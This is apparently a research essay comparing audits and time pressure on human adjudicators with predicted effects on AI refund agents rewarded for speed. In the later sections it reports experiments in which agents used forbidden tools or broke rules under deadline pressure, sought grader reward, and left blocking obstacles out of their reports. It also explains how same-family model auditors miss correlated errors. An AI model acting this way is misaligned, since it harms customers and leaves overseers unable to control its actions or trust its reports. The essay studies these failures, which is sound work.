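The US patent office has also used a one-sided check. From 2000, it had a second reviewer look at applications for business-method patents, which cover ways of doing business such as taking orders online, but only when an examiner was ready to grant them. Since 2025, supervisors have checked senior examiners' first actions whether they accept or reject the claims. There is a good argument for checking patent grants in particular, because examiners already have several reasons to lean toward granting applications.

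The grant rate could fall under such a check for several reasons. The second reviewer may find an older document that the examiner missed, which would improve the evidence. The examiner may also refuse doubtful applications to avoid the extra scrutiny, and applicants may describe their inventions differently so that the office classifies them elsewhere. Comparing the results with European decisions on the same inventions, as Frakes and Wasserman did for drug patents, would help distinguish these causes. If the second reviewer supplied better evidence, grants should fall mainly among applications that the European office rejected.

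Which decisions an audit covers matters more when judges are under time pressure. If an audit covers only grants, each grant risks extra work, so a rushed judge has another reason to refuse. This could offset a shortcut that favors approval. But it would worsen the existing error on disability files with little evidence, where a judge who runs out of time already tends to refuse.

### Features with evidence behind them

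Random sampling is well supported as a way to measure mistakes. In the veterans' study, errors were about as common among decisions that nobody appealed as among decisions overall, which the board could not have learned from appeals. But the veterans' program shows that a random sample gives a misleading score if the reviewers apply a lenient standard, and it provides no evidence that sampling by itself improves decisions.

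An agency could find out whether time pressure makes its decisions worse by regularly scoring samples of them. The UK Home Office, for example, scored samples of asylum decisions while it worked through its older claims in 2023. Such scores show the effect of time pressure only if reviewers apply the same standard throughout and the agency accounts for changes in its staff and in the claims they decide. A new group of caseworkers could lower the scores even without time pressure.

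Ho, Marcus and Ray conclude from research on management that reviews during the work, or before a decision takes effect, tend to achieve more than reviews afterward. But the veterans' board reviewed drafts before judges issued them, and the reviews had no measurable effect. An early review corrects a mistake only if someone finds it and the judge acts on it.

The best evidence of improvement comes from outside courts and benefit offices. *Does peer review work?* describes a trial in Washington State in which Ho had health inspectors make randomly chosen visits to restaurants and other food businesses together and review each other's work. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that this made inspections more accurate and consistent. Two inspectors in the same kitchen can both look for evidence, while an auditor usually has only the finished file. Peer review takes two people's time, however, and colleagues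 who misunderstand the rules in the same way may approve each other's mistakes. In some regions, judges at the US board that hears federal employees' appeals read each other's drafts, but Ho, Marcus and Ray cite no measured effect on those decisions.

Feedback has a weaker record than its popularity suggests. By the early 2000s, the Social Security Administration had found that sending cases back to disability judges hardly changed the judges' behavior, and that the reasons for returning cases stayed much the same from year to year. Ho, Marcus and Ray recommend that agencies give feedback quickly, include the support staff who draft decisions, and tell judges when a review finds no error. These suggestions are reasonable, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to compare different kinds of feedback. Ray helped to build the disability reviews as a senior official in the office that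 ran them, so the authors' favorable view of the reviews partly reflects that experience.

Software can check every draft, not just a sample. The Social Security Administration's Insight program scans draft decisions for more than 30 possible problems, such as a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist, or a finding that a claimant can do a job that her stated limitations rule out. The agency found that adopting Insight was associated with faster processing and fewer errors in its offices, but nobody had rigorously tested whether the program was the cause. The version that Ho, Marcus and Ray describe reads only the draft and not the claimant's file, so it can catch a contradiction but not a missing hospital record, which is the kind of mistake that haste is most likely to produce.

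Several other safeguards are still only recommendations. Ho, Marcus and Ray advise agencies to publish the data behind their accuracy scores so that outsiders can check them, and to choose reviewers who are independent of the people they review. The veterans' board shows why both would be useful, but no study has compared agencies that do these things with agencies that don't. We also don't know whether audit results should affect a decision-maker's rating. Counting them might make judges take reviews more seriously, or make reviewers reluctant to record errors, as the board's official score seems to have done.

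An agency could settle some of this with an experiment in which reviewers check a random sample of both grants and refusals and search for evidence again, and judges must correct each error or explain why not. Outside experts who didn't know which decisions had been reviewed would then decide a sample of the cases afresh. If the agency also varied how much time judges had, it could find out whether audits offset the effects of having less time or only record the errors.

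## What the human evidence predicts for AI agents rewarded for speed

Reviews at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had little effect, partly because judges could decline to fix the errors that reviewers found. A company that trains an AI agent to rule on refund requests has more control, because it can subtract points for every error an audit finds. How well this protects customers depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward for closing cases, and on which of the pressures that changed human decisions can also affect a machine.

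### Which human mechanisms carry over

The evidence on fatigue does not apply directly to AI agents. Long days of hearings wore some disability judges down, but an agent that starts each refund request with a fresh record does no worse on the hundredth than on the first. Agents can still do worse when a single task is long. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, extended travel-planning tasks beyond fifty steps and found that agents met fewer of the users' requirements. Although rest would not help, an agent might similarly get worse toward the end of a long dispute.

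An agent also has no job to lose, so it has no direct counterpart to the fear of dismissal that probably influenced immigration judges. But selection can have a similar effect. If a company tries two agents and chooses the one that resolves more cases, it will tend to keep the one that closes doubtful cases, even if neither agent had any information about the comparison.

The human evidence on limited search applies to AI agents almost unchanged. Developers limit how many steps an agent may take or how much text it may generate, and an agent that reaches the limit before finding the order record is much like an examiner who runs out of hours. Jiang and Tang describe agents that have too few steps left for the required checks and must either skip them or fail the task. They stress that this pressure comes from the agent's situation and is not a psychological state.

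AI agents rewarded for speed should also favor whichever decision takes the least work, though which decision that is will vary between systems. Frakes and Wasserman point out that even a vague patent rejection takes longer than a grant and invites a reply that the examiner must deal with later. Similarly, an AI agent may need only one instruction to the payment system to approve a refund, while refusing it means citing a policy and answering the customer's objections.

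Reinforcement learning is a form of training that strengthens whatever behavior scored well, so rewarding an agent for closing cases can shift it toward the work that is measured. The worker in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model makes the same shift by comparing pay with effort, but training can produce it without the agent making any such comparison.

### When an agent closes a case

Suppose the agent can either decide a refund request, which closes it, or escalate it to a person. It earns R for closing a case, whether or not the decision is right, and E for escalating it. The company audits closed cases with probability a and subtracts L for each error it detects. If p is the agent's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its decision being right, closing the case earns an average of

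R − a(1 − p)L.

The agent does better by closing than by escalating when this is more than E, which means when

p > 1 − (R − E)/(aL).

The right-hand side is the agent's closing threshold. It determines whether the agent decides the case at all, whereas the decision threshold separates approving from refusing.

Let R be 1, E be 0 and L be 20. If the company audits half of the closed cases, an error loses 10 points on average, and the agent closes a case when it is more than 90 percent sure. If the company audits a tenth of them, that threshold drops to 50 percent. At 5 percent, an error loses one point on average, the same amount that closing earns, so the threshold is zero. Doubling R while auditing half the cases lowers the threshold from 90 to 80 percent.

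Exams that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank also have a zero threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most popular tests of language models work this way, so a model does best by guessing, however unsure it is.

The company's preferred threshold may be much higher. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows that total costs are lowest when an agent escalates whenever its confidence is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. If an error costs the company 20 times as much as escalating, the agent should be 95 percent sure before it closes a case. With a penalty of 20, the company would have to audit every case to get that threshold. If it audits only 5 percent of cases, it needs a penalty of 400.

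Suppose customers make 1,000 requests. The agent's confidence in its answer is 98 percent for 500 of them, 85 percent for 300 and 60 percent for 200. People get 97 percent of escalated cases right.

| Reward for closing | Share audited | Closing threshold | Cases the agent closes | Agent's errors | All errors, including people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 500 | 10 | 25 |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 800 | 55 | 61 |
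| 1 | 10% | 50% | 1,000 | 135 | 135 |

These figures assume that the agent's confidence is calibrated, so that it is right in 90 percent of the cases where it is 90 percent sure. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that, under a similar scoring rule, the incentive does not ensure that a model estimates its chance of success accurately. If the agent overestimates its accuracy by ten percentage points, a threshold of 90 percent lets through cases where it has only an 80 percent chance of being right.

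The formula also assumes that auditors choose closed cases at random and recognize every error, that escalating never brings a penalty, that extra work has no downside for the agent, and that the agent maximizes its average score. Training pushes an agent toward a higher score but doesn't guarantee the maximum. The formula therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than the exact threshold.

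### Five predictions

Once work has a cost, the same reasoning gives five predictions for an agent with a speed reward.

1. Errors gather on the outcome that takes the least work. Suppose refusing costs the agent half a point more than approving. If an error loses 10 points on average, the agent approves any request with more than a 47.5 percent chance of being valid. If an error loses only one point, it approves anything above 25 percent. Where refusing is easier, the extra errors should be wrong refusals.

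2. Escalation and requests for information fall. Suppose asking for a receipt would raise the agent's chance of being right from 92 to 99 percent but cost half a point in delay. The receipt is worth 0.7 points when the company audits half the cases and 0.14 when it audits a tenth, so with fewer audits the agent stops asking.

3. Harder cases suffer most. In the refund example, the 200 hardest requests produce 6 errors when people decide them and 80 when the agent does.

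4. Reported resolution rises faster than correct resolution. When the company cuts its audits from half to a tenth, the agent closes twice as many cases, but its correct decisions rise by only 77 percent, from 490 to 865. Across all 1,000 customers, correct decisions fall from 975 to 865.

5. The effects shrink when audits cover both outcomes. If the company detects half of wrong refusals but only a tenth of wrong approvals, and both take equal work, the agent should approve any request with more than a 17 percent chance of being valid. If it detects both equally often, that figure returns to 50 percent.

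The third prediction needs a qualification, because extra work helps only if the agent can use it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, found that the length of a model's reasoning mattered mainly on math problems the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. On the hardest problems, the model usually failed however long it reasoned.

Easy cases can also suffer if the pressure falls mainly on them. In *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), Peng, Ouyang and colleagues compared training with and without a penalty for long answers. One model got 76.1 percent of grade-school math problems right with the penalty and 85.1 percent without it. On competition problems, it got 23.3 percent right with the penalty and 25.0 percent without it. The penalty shortened its answers by 78 percent on the grade-school problems but by only 9 percent on the competition problems.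 Cutting an agent's work will therefore probably do the most harm to cases it could have got right with more effort. The hardest cases will probably suffer mainly because the agent stops escalating them.

The fifth prediction matters for refunds because, as Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) notes, people who wrongly receive a benefit don't complain. In Prendergast's model, one efficient response is to bias oversight against consumers. For a shop, that could mean auditing approvals more often than refusals to make up for the complaints it never receives. But detecting both kinds of error equally often removes only the tilt toward one outcome, and if a company detects just a tenth of each kind, its agent still closes almost everything.

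The predictions also depend on how the company hurries the agent. A higher reward for closing cases, with no penalty for time, might make the agent ask for more receipts, because a receipt could let it close a case it would otherwise escalate. A penalty for computation can increase escalation. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives a rule for when a weaker model should hand its task to a stronger one. Under this rule, the weaker model needs more confidence to keep the task when the penalty for the remaining steps is larger. For example, a model that would hand over below 90 percent confidence at the end of a task would do so below 94 percent at the start if the penalty for the remaining steps were 4 percent of the penalty for an error.

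If escalating counts as closing, E equals R, and the agent should escalate everything it isn't certain about. English hospitals under the four-hour target had a similar incentive, because admitting a patient ended the measured wait.

### Whether time still matters to a fast machine

For simple decisions, an AI agent largely has the time it needs, because it can read a long file far faster than a judge can. In experiments reported in *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026), a decision by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 model cost about $0.00031 when it answered at once and $0.00055 when it could reason first. That difference is too small to justify a company risking a wrong refund.

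The same experiments showed that delay can still matter. The model had to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and the system automatically rejected a sample if no answer came in time. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, the answers that arrived late would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived on time. So multiplying the share of answers that arrived on time by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit that reasoning delivered. A company that reports speed and accuracy separately could overestimate the benefit in the same way.

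Busy servers made the delays worse. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to a small model on one processor from 8 to 56, the share of reasoned answers that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2 to 1.4 percent. Companies can add processors more easily than courts can add judges, but they have to pay for them. The experiment used artificial decisions with very short deadlines, so its results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary refund agent would run out of time.

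Developers trade quality for speed in real products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default reasoning effort of its coding agent in March 2026 because long delays made the program appear frozen. Internal tests had found only slightly lower performance, but users complained, and Anthropic reversed the change in April.

An AI agent also has to wait for some evidence, just as a person does. It may read a receipt in a second, but only after the customer sends it. If its score falls while the case stays open, it has the same reason as a hurried judge to decide without the receipt.

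### Telling the agent its threshold

A company can tell an AI agent to close only cases it is 95 percent sure about, whereas it can't reset a human judge's standards just by specifying a number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating such a threshold, t, in test questions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer loses 9 points and a right one earns 1, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 90 percent.

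Small models often fail to follow such instructions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models on factual questions. At a threshold of 75 percent, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent should have increased abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 points. Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work abstained more at higher thresholds, but at 75 and 90 percent they would have scored better by never answering.

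In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B partly followed its threshold. A one-point change in the model's confidence affected its decisions about two thirds as much as a one-point change in the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give the objection more support. They tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals. When they gave the models information about accuracy but not about costs, the accuracy at which a model escalated half its cases ranged from 53 percent to over 100. They then told the models that an error costs four times as much as escalating, which means a model should escalate when accuracy is below 75 percent. With both this information and more reasoning, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and escalating 87.1 percent of the time, up from 64.7. A small model that they trained to calculate the costs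 chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it hadn't been trained on.

That model had to be given the likely accuracy of its prediction. Without that figure, it generated made-up ones and chose correctly about 84 percent of the time. A real refund request doesn't come with an accuracy figure. The company could estimate the agent's confidence separately and apply the threshold outside the model. In Moon's tests, this worked well with a 50 percent threshold when the estimates came from similar questions. When they came from easier questions, a 75 percent threshold did worse than never answering. The company would therefore have to check a sample of its own cases to set the threshold properly.

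The developer would also have to fix the reward. If it tells the agent to be 95 percent sure before closing but trains it with a reward that favors closing whenever it is more than 50 percent sure, training will work against the instruction. Reinforcement learning may also make the agent's confidence less accurate, as seems to have happened with OpenAI's older GPT-4 model, which was well calibrated before that stage of training.

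### No private motives, but shared errors

Some of the human results may come from private motives. Examiners might relax after a promotion, and judges might try to keep their jobs by ruling the way their employer prefers. An agent without such motives could be less vulnerable to pressure.

This objection is a good reason not to assume that any effect will be as large in AI agents as in people. But the closing formula requires only a reward that favors closing, and people's private motives also protected against bad decisions. Many of the disability judges GAO surveyed used their own time to keep up with their cases, and Indian loan officers paid by volume still turned some applicants down. An agent can't keep working past its step limit, and it will have a similar concern for accuracy only if its training produced one.

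People also differ from one another in ways that copies of a model do not. Disability judges in the same office, for example, differ widely in their decisions. Using one model for every case could remove much of the unfairness this causes, but if the model misreads a type of receipt, it will probably misread it for every customer who sends one.

Switching to another company's model may not help much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that whether models agree too much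 depends on the baseline used for comparison, since some questions are hard for all of them.

An audit by another model is weaker if that model makes the same errors as the agent. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. If the auditing model repeats 60 percent of the refund agent's errors, an audit of half the closed cases detects only a fifth of the errors. The agent's closing threshold then falls from 90 to 75 percent, although the company can still report that it audits half its cases.

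## Experiments on AI models under deadlines and speed rewards

A company can hurry an AI refund agent by telling it that time is short, cutting it off after ten seconds, or training it with rewards for closing cases faster. Researchers often call all three "pressure", but they affect different things. An instruction changes only the agent's input, and the company can remove it at any time. A cut-off gives the agent less time whether or not its instructions mention the limit. Training changes the agent itself, so it may keep rushing even without a time instruction or a cut-off.

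In 2018, the Justice Department told immigration judges to work faster, left the slower ones less time per case, and tied their performance ratings to output. With an AI model, researchers can apply each of these pressures separately.

A time limit doesn't necessarily create pressure even for people (paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the same seems to be true of language models. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), models negotiated against a real clock. Some learned the time limit only at the start, and some saw the seconds left at every turn. Others saw no countdown but read at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. Models with the urgent reminder closed the most deals, and those that learned the limit only at the start closed the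 fewest. The reminder didn't include the time left, so its wording affected the number of deals more than the countdown did.

### Prompts that urge a model on

Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026), in *GAIN*, gave people and seven AI models workplace dilemmas from a set of 1,200. In one, a large customer will cancel unless the company builds a special feature, but a company rule forbids custom features. The person or model could follow the rule, break it, or escalate to a superior. Some versions added a reason to break the rule, such as a threat of bad publicity, a private word from an executive, or a bonus that depended on keeping the customer.

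People followed the rule 71.8 percent of the time in the plain dilemmas and 42 to 52 percent of the time in those with an added reason, depending on the reason. When a reason was added, OpenAI's GPT-5 mostly passed the dilemma to a superior instead, doing so in 54 to 72 percent of cases, up from 31.3 percent in the plain dilemmas. The bonus raised the rate at which people broke the rule from 10.9 to 20.1 percent, whereas GPT-5 and two other OpenAI models broke it in at most 4 percent of cases.

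The experiment did not put the models under time pressure, so its result, though encouraging, does not show that a hurried agent would keep escalating. None of the five added reasons was a shortage of time, and escalating took no more work than the other answers. The bonus was the closest to a speed reward, but the models only read about it, and their choice did not affect their own training or scoring.

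The dilemmas also had no right answers. Seven people judged each one, and they agreed only slightly more than they would by chance (0.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). We can't say whether GPT-5's extra escalations prevented mistakes or wasted a manager's time. Its caution also wasn't typical of the models. Google's Gemma 3 and two other small models broke the rule in 68 to 76 percent of the plain dilemmas, and GPT-4.1-mini escalated nearly 80 percent of them.

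Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, found much worse behavior. They gave an agent a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbade one tool and described the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error that the agent couldn't fix. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly insistent messages from increasingly senior people, for example about an approaching deadline.

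Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6 percent of runs without pressure and 46.9 percent with it. The rate was 46.4 percent when the pressure came from messages about time, and between 42.8 and 49.0 percent for the other kinds of pressure. The models varied widely under pressure, with OpenAI's o3 using the forbidden tool in 10.5 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79.0 percent.

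The increase from 18.6 to 46.9 percent overstates the messages' effect. A run counted as a failure as soon as the agent used the forbidden tool once, and each new message gave the agent another round to do so. Some agents would probably have used it eventually even if the messages had only asked for an update. Still, the messages seem to have had some effect. For six of the 12 models, more runs failed in the round after the first message than in the round before it. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 4 percent of runs failed before the first message and another 27 percent failed immediately after it.

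The two experiments' results probably differ mainly because Kawarada and colleagues gave the models an acceptable alternative to deciding the case themselves. Escalating was one of three listed answers, and it ended the case. In the experiment by Sehwag and colleagues, an agent that gave up got the next message, and only the forbidden tool could finish the task. A refund agent's situation is closer to *GAIN* if it can finish with a case by passing it to a person, and closer to *PropensityBench* if the company's staff keep sending the case back with a note to resolve it.

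What models say they would do can also differ from what they do. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, they answered "no" in over 99 percent of cases, yet they used it at the rates above. The tool's name also made a large difference. OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 15.8 percent of runs when its name sounded harmful and in 59.3 percent when it sounded innocent, although the warning was the same. A questionnaire may therefore make an agent look more careful than it will be after its permitted tool has failed several times.

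### When the rules leave no way to meet the deadline

Jiang and Tang gave agents urgent tasks that conflicted with rules. One agent had to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9 a.m. under a rule against flying, but the fastest train would arrive five hours late. The table shows the share of rules that agents followed, and how often they either did what the user wanted or properly refused an impossible task.

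| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | High pressure, urgency hidden from the planner | Goals reached, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 56.1% | 60.9% → 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 55.8% | 66.3% → 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 35.4% | 12.2% → 11.6% |

GPT-4o broke more rules but also reached more goals. A company that counted only completed trips would have thought the agent had improved, which is consistent with reported resolution rising faster than correct resolution. Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and reached fewer goals, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model.

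Jiang and Tang attribute the broken rules to the agent's perception of pressure. To test this, they hid the urgent messages and failed attempts from the part of the agent that makes plans. This recovered 9 of the 22 percentage points Gemini had lost, but fewer than 2 of the 17 GPT-4o had lost. Most of GPT-4o's decline therefore came from the tasks being harder to complete within the rules, unless its planner could still work out that the task was urgent.

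When asked to check its own plan for violations, GPT-4o followed 52.9 percent of the rules under high pressure, slightly fewer than without the check. It often argued in its written reasoning that it could set aside a rule in an emergency, and the check gave it another opportunity to make that argument.

*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) offers a simple way to think about these results. It describes pressure as the work an agent still has to do divided by the capacity it has left, multiplied by a factor for the user's urgency. An agent that needs 20 more steps faces twice as much pressure with 10 steps left as with 20. This description is conceptual and isn't meant for calculating when an agent will fail. Both papers report the same figures for GPT-4o and Gemini, so the later one doesn't replicate the earlier one.

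### Real limits on time

A real deadline can make decisions worse even if the model reasons just as it would without one. Barazandeh and colleagues measured this with their simulated laboratory samples, where they could calculate the best decision exactly.

Each decision was scored by its regret, the difference in value between the best decision on the available evidence and the decision the model made. If a sample has a probability p of being good, accepting it is worth 2p − 1 and rejecting it is worth almost exactly zero. If the evidence makes a sample 90 percent likely to be good, accepting it is worth 0.8, so a model that rejects it has a regret of 0.8. Rejecting a sample that is 55 percent likely to be good produces a regret of 0.1. Regret counts clear mistakes more heavily than close ones, and luck doesn't affect it.

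Without deadlines, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average regret of 0.268 when it answered at once and 0.057 when it could reason first, a reduction of 79 percent. Most of the regret from immediate answers, 0.189 of it, came from asking to continue working on a sample when no time was left and accepting was best. Answering without reasoning led the model to leave open cases it should have decided, rather than making it too eager to close them.

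In the next experiment, the model could only accept or reject, and late answers counted as rejections. Reasoning was worth 0.123 more than answering at once when the model had 60 seconds per decision, but only 0.005 more when it had 2.1 seconds. At the shorter deadline, 98.8 percent of immediate answers arrived in time, compared with 54.5 percent of reasoned ones. The 0.123 and 0.005 figures use the actual outcomes for new samples, so they aren't directly comparable with the regret figures.

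The deadline removed nearly all the benefit of reasoning, mainly because late answers were discarded. The system rejected by default, so it wrongly refused good samples that the model would have accepted. An examiner who runs out of time makes the opposite error and wrongly grants, because her default is to grant. Barazandeh and colleagues also rescored a set of answers as if late ones were acceptances, and late answers then did much more damage. A company that puts a time limit on an agent should therefore choose the default outcome as carefully as it chooses the limit.

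The results also depended on when the clock started. When Barazandeh and colleagues started it as soon as the evidence became available, preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds. At least 96.5 percent of answers then missed the 2.1-second deadline, whether or not the model had reasoned, and a faster model would hardly have helped.

Short deadlines did the most harm to hard decisions, as the evidence from humans suggests. In a comparison of four models, Anthropic's more capable Claude Opus 5.5 chose correctly on 88 percent of the hard decisions when it had enough time. Its median response time was 7.8 seconds on those decisions and 2.8 seconds on easy ones. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, no model gained more than 0.044 per hard decision over rejecting everything, when the maximum possible gain was 0.422. The models that spent longer on hard cases missed the deadline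 on them.

A model that decides well without reasoning loses less when a deadline limits its time to reason. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a regret of 0.062 without reasoning and 0.047 with it, and Barazandeh and colleagues found no reliable effect of deadlines on the value of its reasoning. Under a 2.1-second deadline, Sonnet answering immediately also did better than Opus, most of whose answers arrived too late. The best model for a refund desk could therefore depend on how long customers will wait.

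Telling Haiku and Opus the real deadline, instead of saying they had 60 seconds, barely helped. In Barazandeh and colleagues' experiment, it changed the estimated value of the answers that arrived in time by at most 0.02, though the margin of error allows for changes of up to about 0.05. Models also responded weakly to a stated time limit in the negotiations.

### Training with a length penalty

Developers already use one kind of speed reward in training, a length penalty, which takes points off for each token, or fragment of a word, that a model writes while working out its answer. The 2025 survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* calls this a primary way to make reasoning models more efficient.

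In the version that Peng and colleagues analyze, a correct answer scores 1 − γl, where l is its length in tokens and γ is a small number, and a wrong answer scores zero. Suppose γ is 0.0001 and, on an easy question, the model is right 80 percent of the time after 1,000 tokens and 85 percent of the time after 3,000. Its average score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 for the short answer and 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.595 for the long one, so training favors the short answer despite its lower accuracy. On a hard question, suppose the longer answer raises accuracy from 10 to 30 percent. The average scores are then 0.09 and 0.21, so training favors the long answer.

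Peng and colleagues observe that simply adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often lowers performance, and one fault they identify is that the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the question. The outcome also depends on whether the penalty applies to wrong answers. If it does, the longer answer to the hard question gains 20 points of accuracy but loses 20 points to the penalty, so it no longer earns a higher reward than the shorter one.

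Some developers penalize slowness more than error. In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025), a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an answer that runs past the maximum length scores −1. A model might have a 25 percent chance of being right if it guesses now. If it keeps working, it might have a 60 percent chance of finishing within the limit, and a 90 percent chance of being right if it finishes. Guessing would score 0.25 on average and working on would score 0.54 − 0.40 = 0.14, so the model would do better by guessing, even though working on would produce a correct answer more than twice as often.

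Developers know that length penalties can lower accuracy and have tried to prevent it. *Learning When to Stop* (2025) describes one attempt, in which the penalty compared each correct answer only with other correct answers to the same question and averaged out to zero, so a model could not raise its overall score just by writing less. Models still sometimes lost accuracy by shortening their reasoning. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy stayed fairly stable as answers got shorter, but it collapsed once they fell below the length the model needed. A developer who tightened the penalty gradually could easily mistake the early stability for proof that further tightening was safe.

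Another approach is to penalize time less on hard questions, much as the patent office allots more hours to complex technologies. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) multiplies the time penalty on correct answers by the share of attempts that solve the question, raised to a power. If the power is 1, a question that the model solves in 90 percent of attempts gets nine times the penalty of one it solves in 10 percent. This helps on hard questions only if the model can already solve them sometimes. It also doesn't help a refund agent that ought to stop and ask for a document.

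### Whether the score leaves room for "I don't know"

An agent that can't decline a case has to guess when it runs short of time, so a test of speed rewards also needs to look at abstention. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al.) argues that scoring answers only as right or wrong favors guessing, even without a reward for speed.

The usual remedy is to subtract points for a wrong answer and give zero for abstaining. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes two earlier methods that do this. TruthRL subtracts 1 point, which makes answering worthwhile when the model is more than 50 percent confident, and the other method trains a separate model for each penalty size. The paper's own method trains one model to follow different confidence targets and largely preserves the model's general abilities.

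*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing how a speed reward affects abstention. The researchers trained four small models on a mix of answerable questions and questions that lacked necessary information, such as a math problem with one number removed. A model got credit for answering the answerable questions correctly and for declining to answer the others. Each model was trained in three ways: for accuracy alone, for accuracy with a length penalty, and for accuracy with a penalty only for redundant reasoning, which meant anything after the model first noted that information was missing.

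| Training | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens per answerable question | Tokens per unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1,055 | 1,261 |
| Accuracy alone | −2 points | 1,068 | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | −9 points | 275 | 243 |
| Accuracy and redundancy penalty | −3 points | 689 | 591 |

The length penalty shortened the models' reasoning by about three quarters and left accuracy 7 points lower than training for accuracy alone did. The models still abstained, and all three kinds of training made them better at recognizing unanswerable questions.

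That result may not contradict the prediction that a speed reward makes agents escalate less, because a correct abstention here earned full credit and was often the quickest way to earn it. About 60 percent of the training questions were unanswerable, and the prompt told models to stop as soon as they noticed that something was missing. A refund agent that gets no credit for escalating has a different incentive. The result is closer to what happened in the English hospitals where admitting a patient stopped the clock. The main results also don't show how often each model declined questions it could have answered.

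Much of the reasoning that the training removed had been unnecessary. Before training, models noticed that information was missing within about the first quarter of their reasoning, but kept reasoning anyway. Penalizing only the reasoning after that point cut the total by 44 percent with little loss of accuracy. The Rome judges had also saved time safely, by closing the gaps between hearings, but in both cases someone first had to find out where time was being wasted.

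Tsvilodub and colleagues then told the models that a task was very important and that they should reason in detail. On unanswerable questions, the models trained with the length penalty added about 100 tokens, and those trained for accuracy alone added about 340. The researchers interpret this as a loss of flexibility. But relative to their usual length, the models with the length penalty increased their reasoning at least as much. The prompt clearly didn't undo the training, since these models still wrote only about a quarter as much as the others. A company that trains an agent to be fast probably can't make it careful again just by adding a sentence to its instructions.

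### Whether the habit would spread to other work

A model that learned to answer math questions briefly won't necessarily rush a refund request. Three recent publications are relevant, but none tests a speed reward.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and that its users or developers favored another. Later versions more often chose the behavior they had been taught the grader favored. An agent like this might start to rush if it came to believe that it was graded on how many cases it closed, even if its training had never rewarded speed.

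*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a mathematical account of how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If that is right, an agent trained on many kinds of tasks would be more likely to look for whatever its new employer rewards. The prediction does not establish whether the agent would also sacrifice accuracy for speed.

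OpenAI (2026) reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An auditor who read only the agent's account would have no reason to look for the file. Extra instructions in the company's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI did not vary how much it rewarded speed, so there is no basis for blaming the omissions on haste.

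### The missing experiment

The table compares the predictions for agents with a speed reward with the closest results so far.

| Prediction | Closest result | Why it isn't a test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors gather on the outcome that takes least work | Late answers about samples became rejections | The system chose the rejection, not the model |
| Escalation and requests for information fall | GPT-5 escalated more; small models abstained more after training | Escalating or abstaining lost no points |
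| Harder cases suffer most | Short deadlines removed most of the value on hard samples | The limit was real, but no reward for speed was involved |
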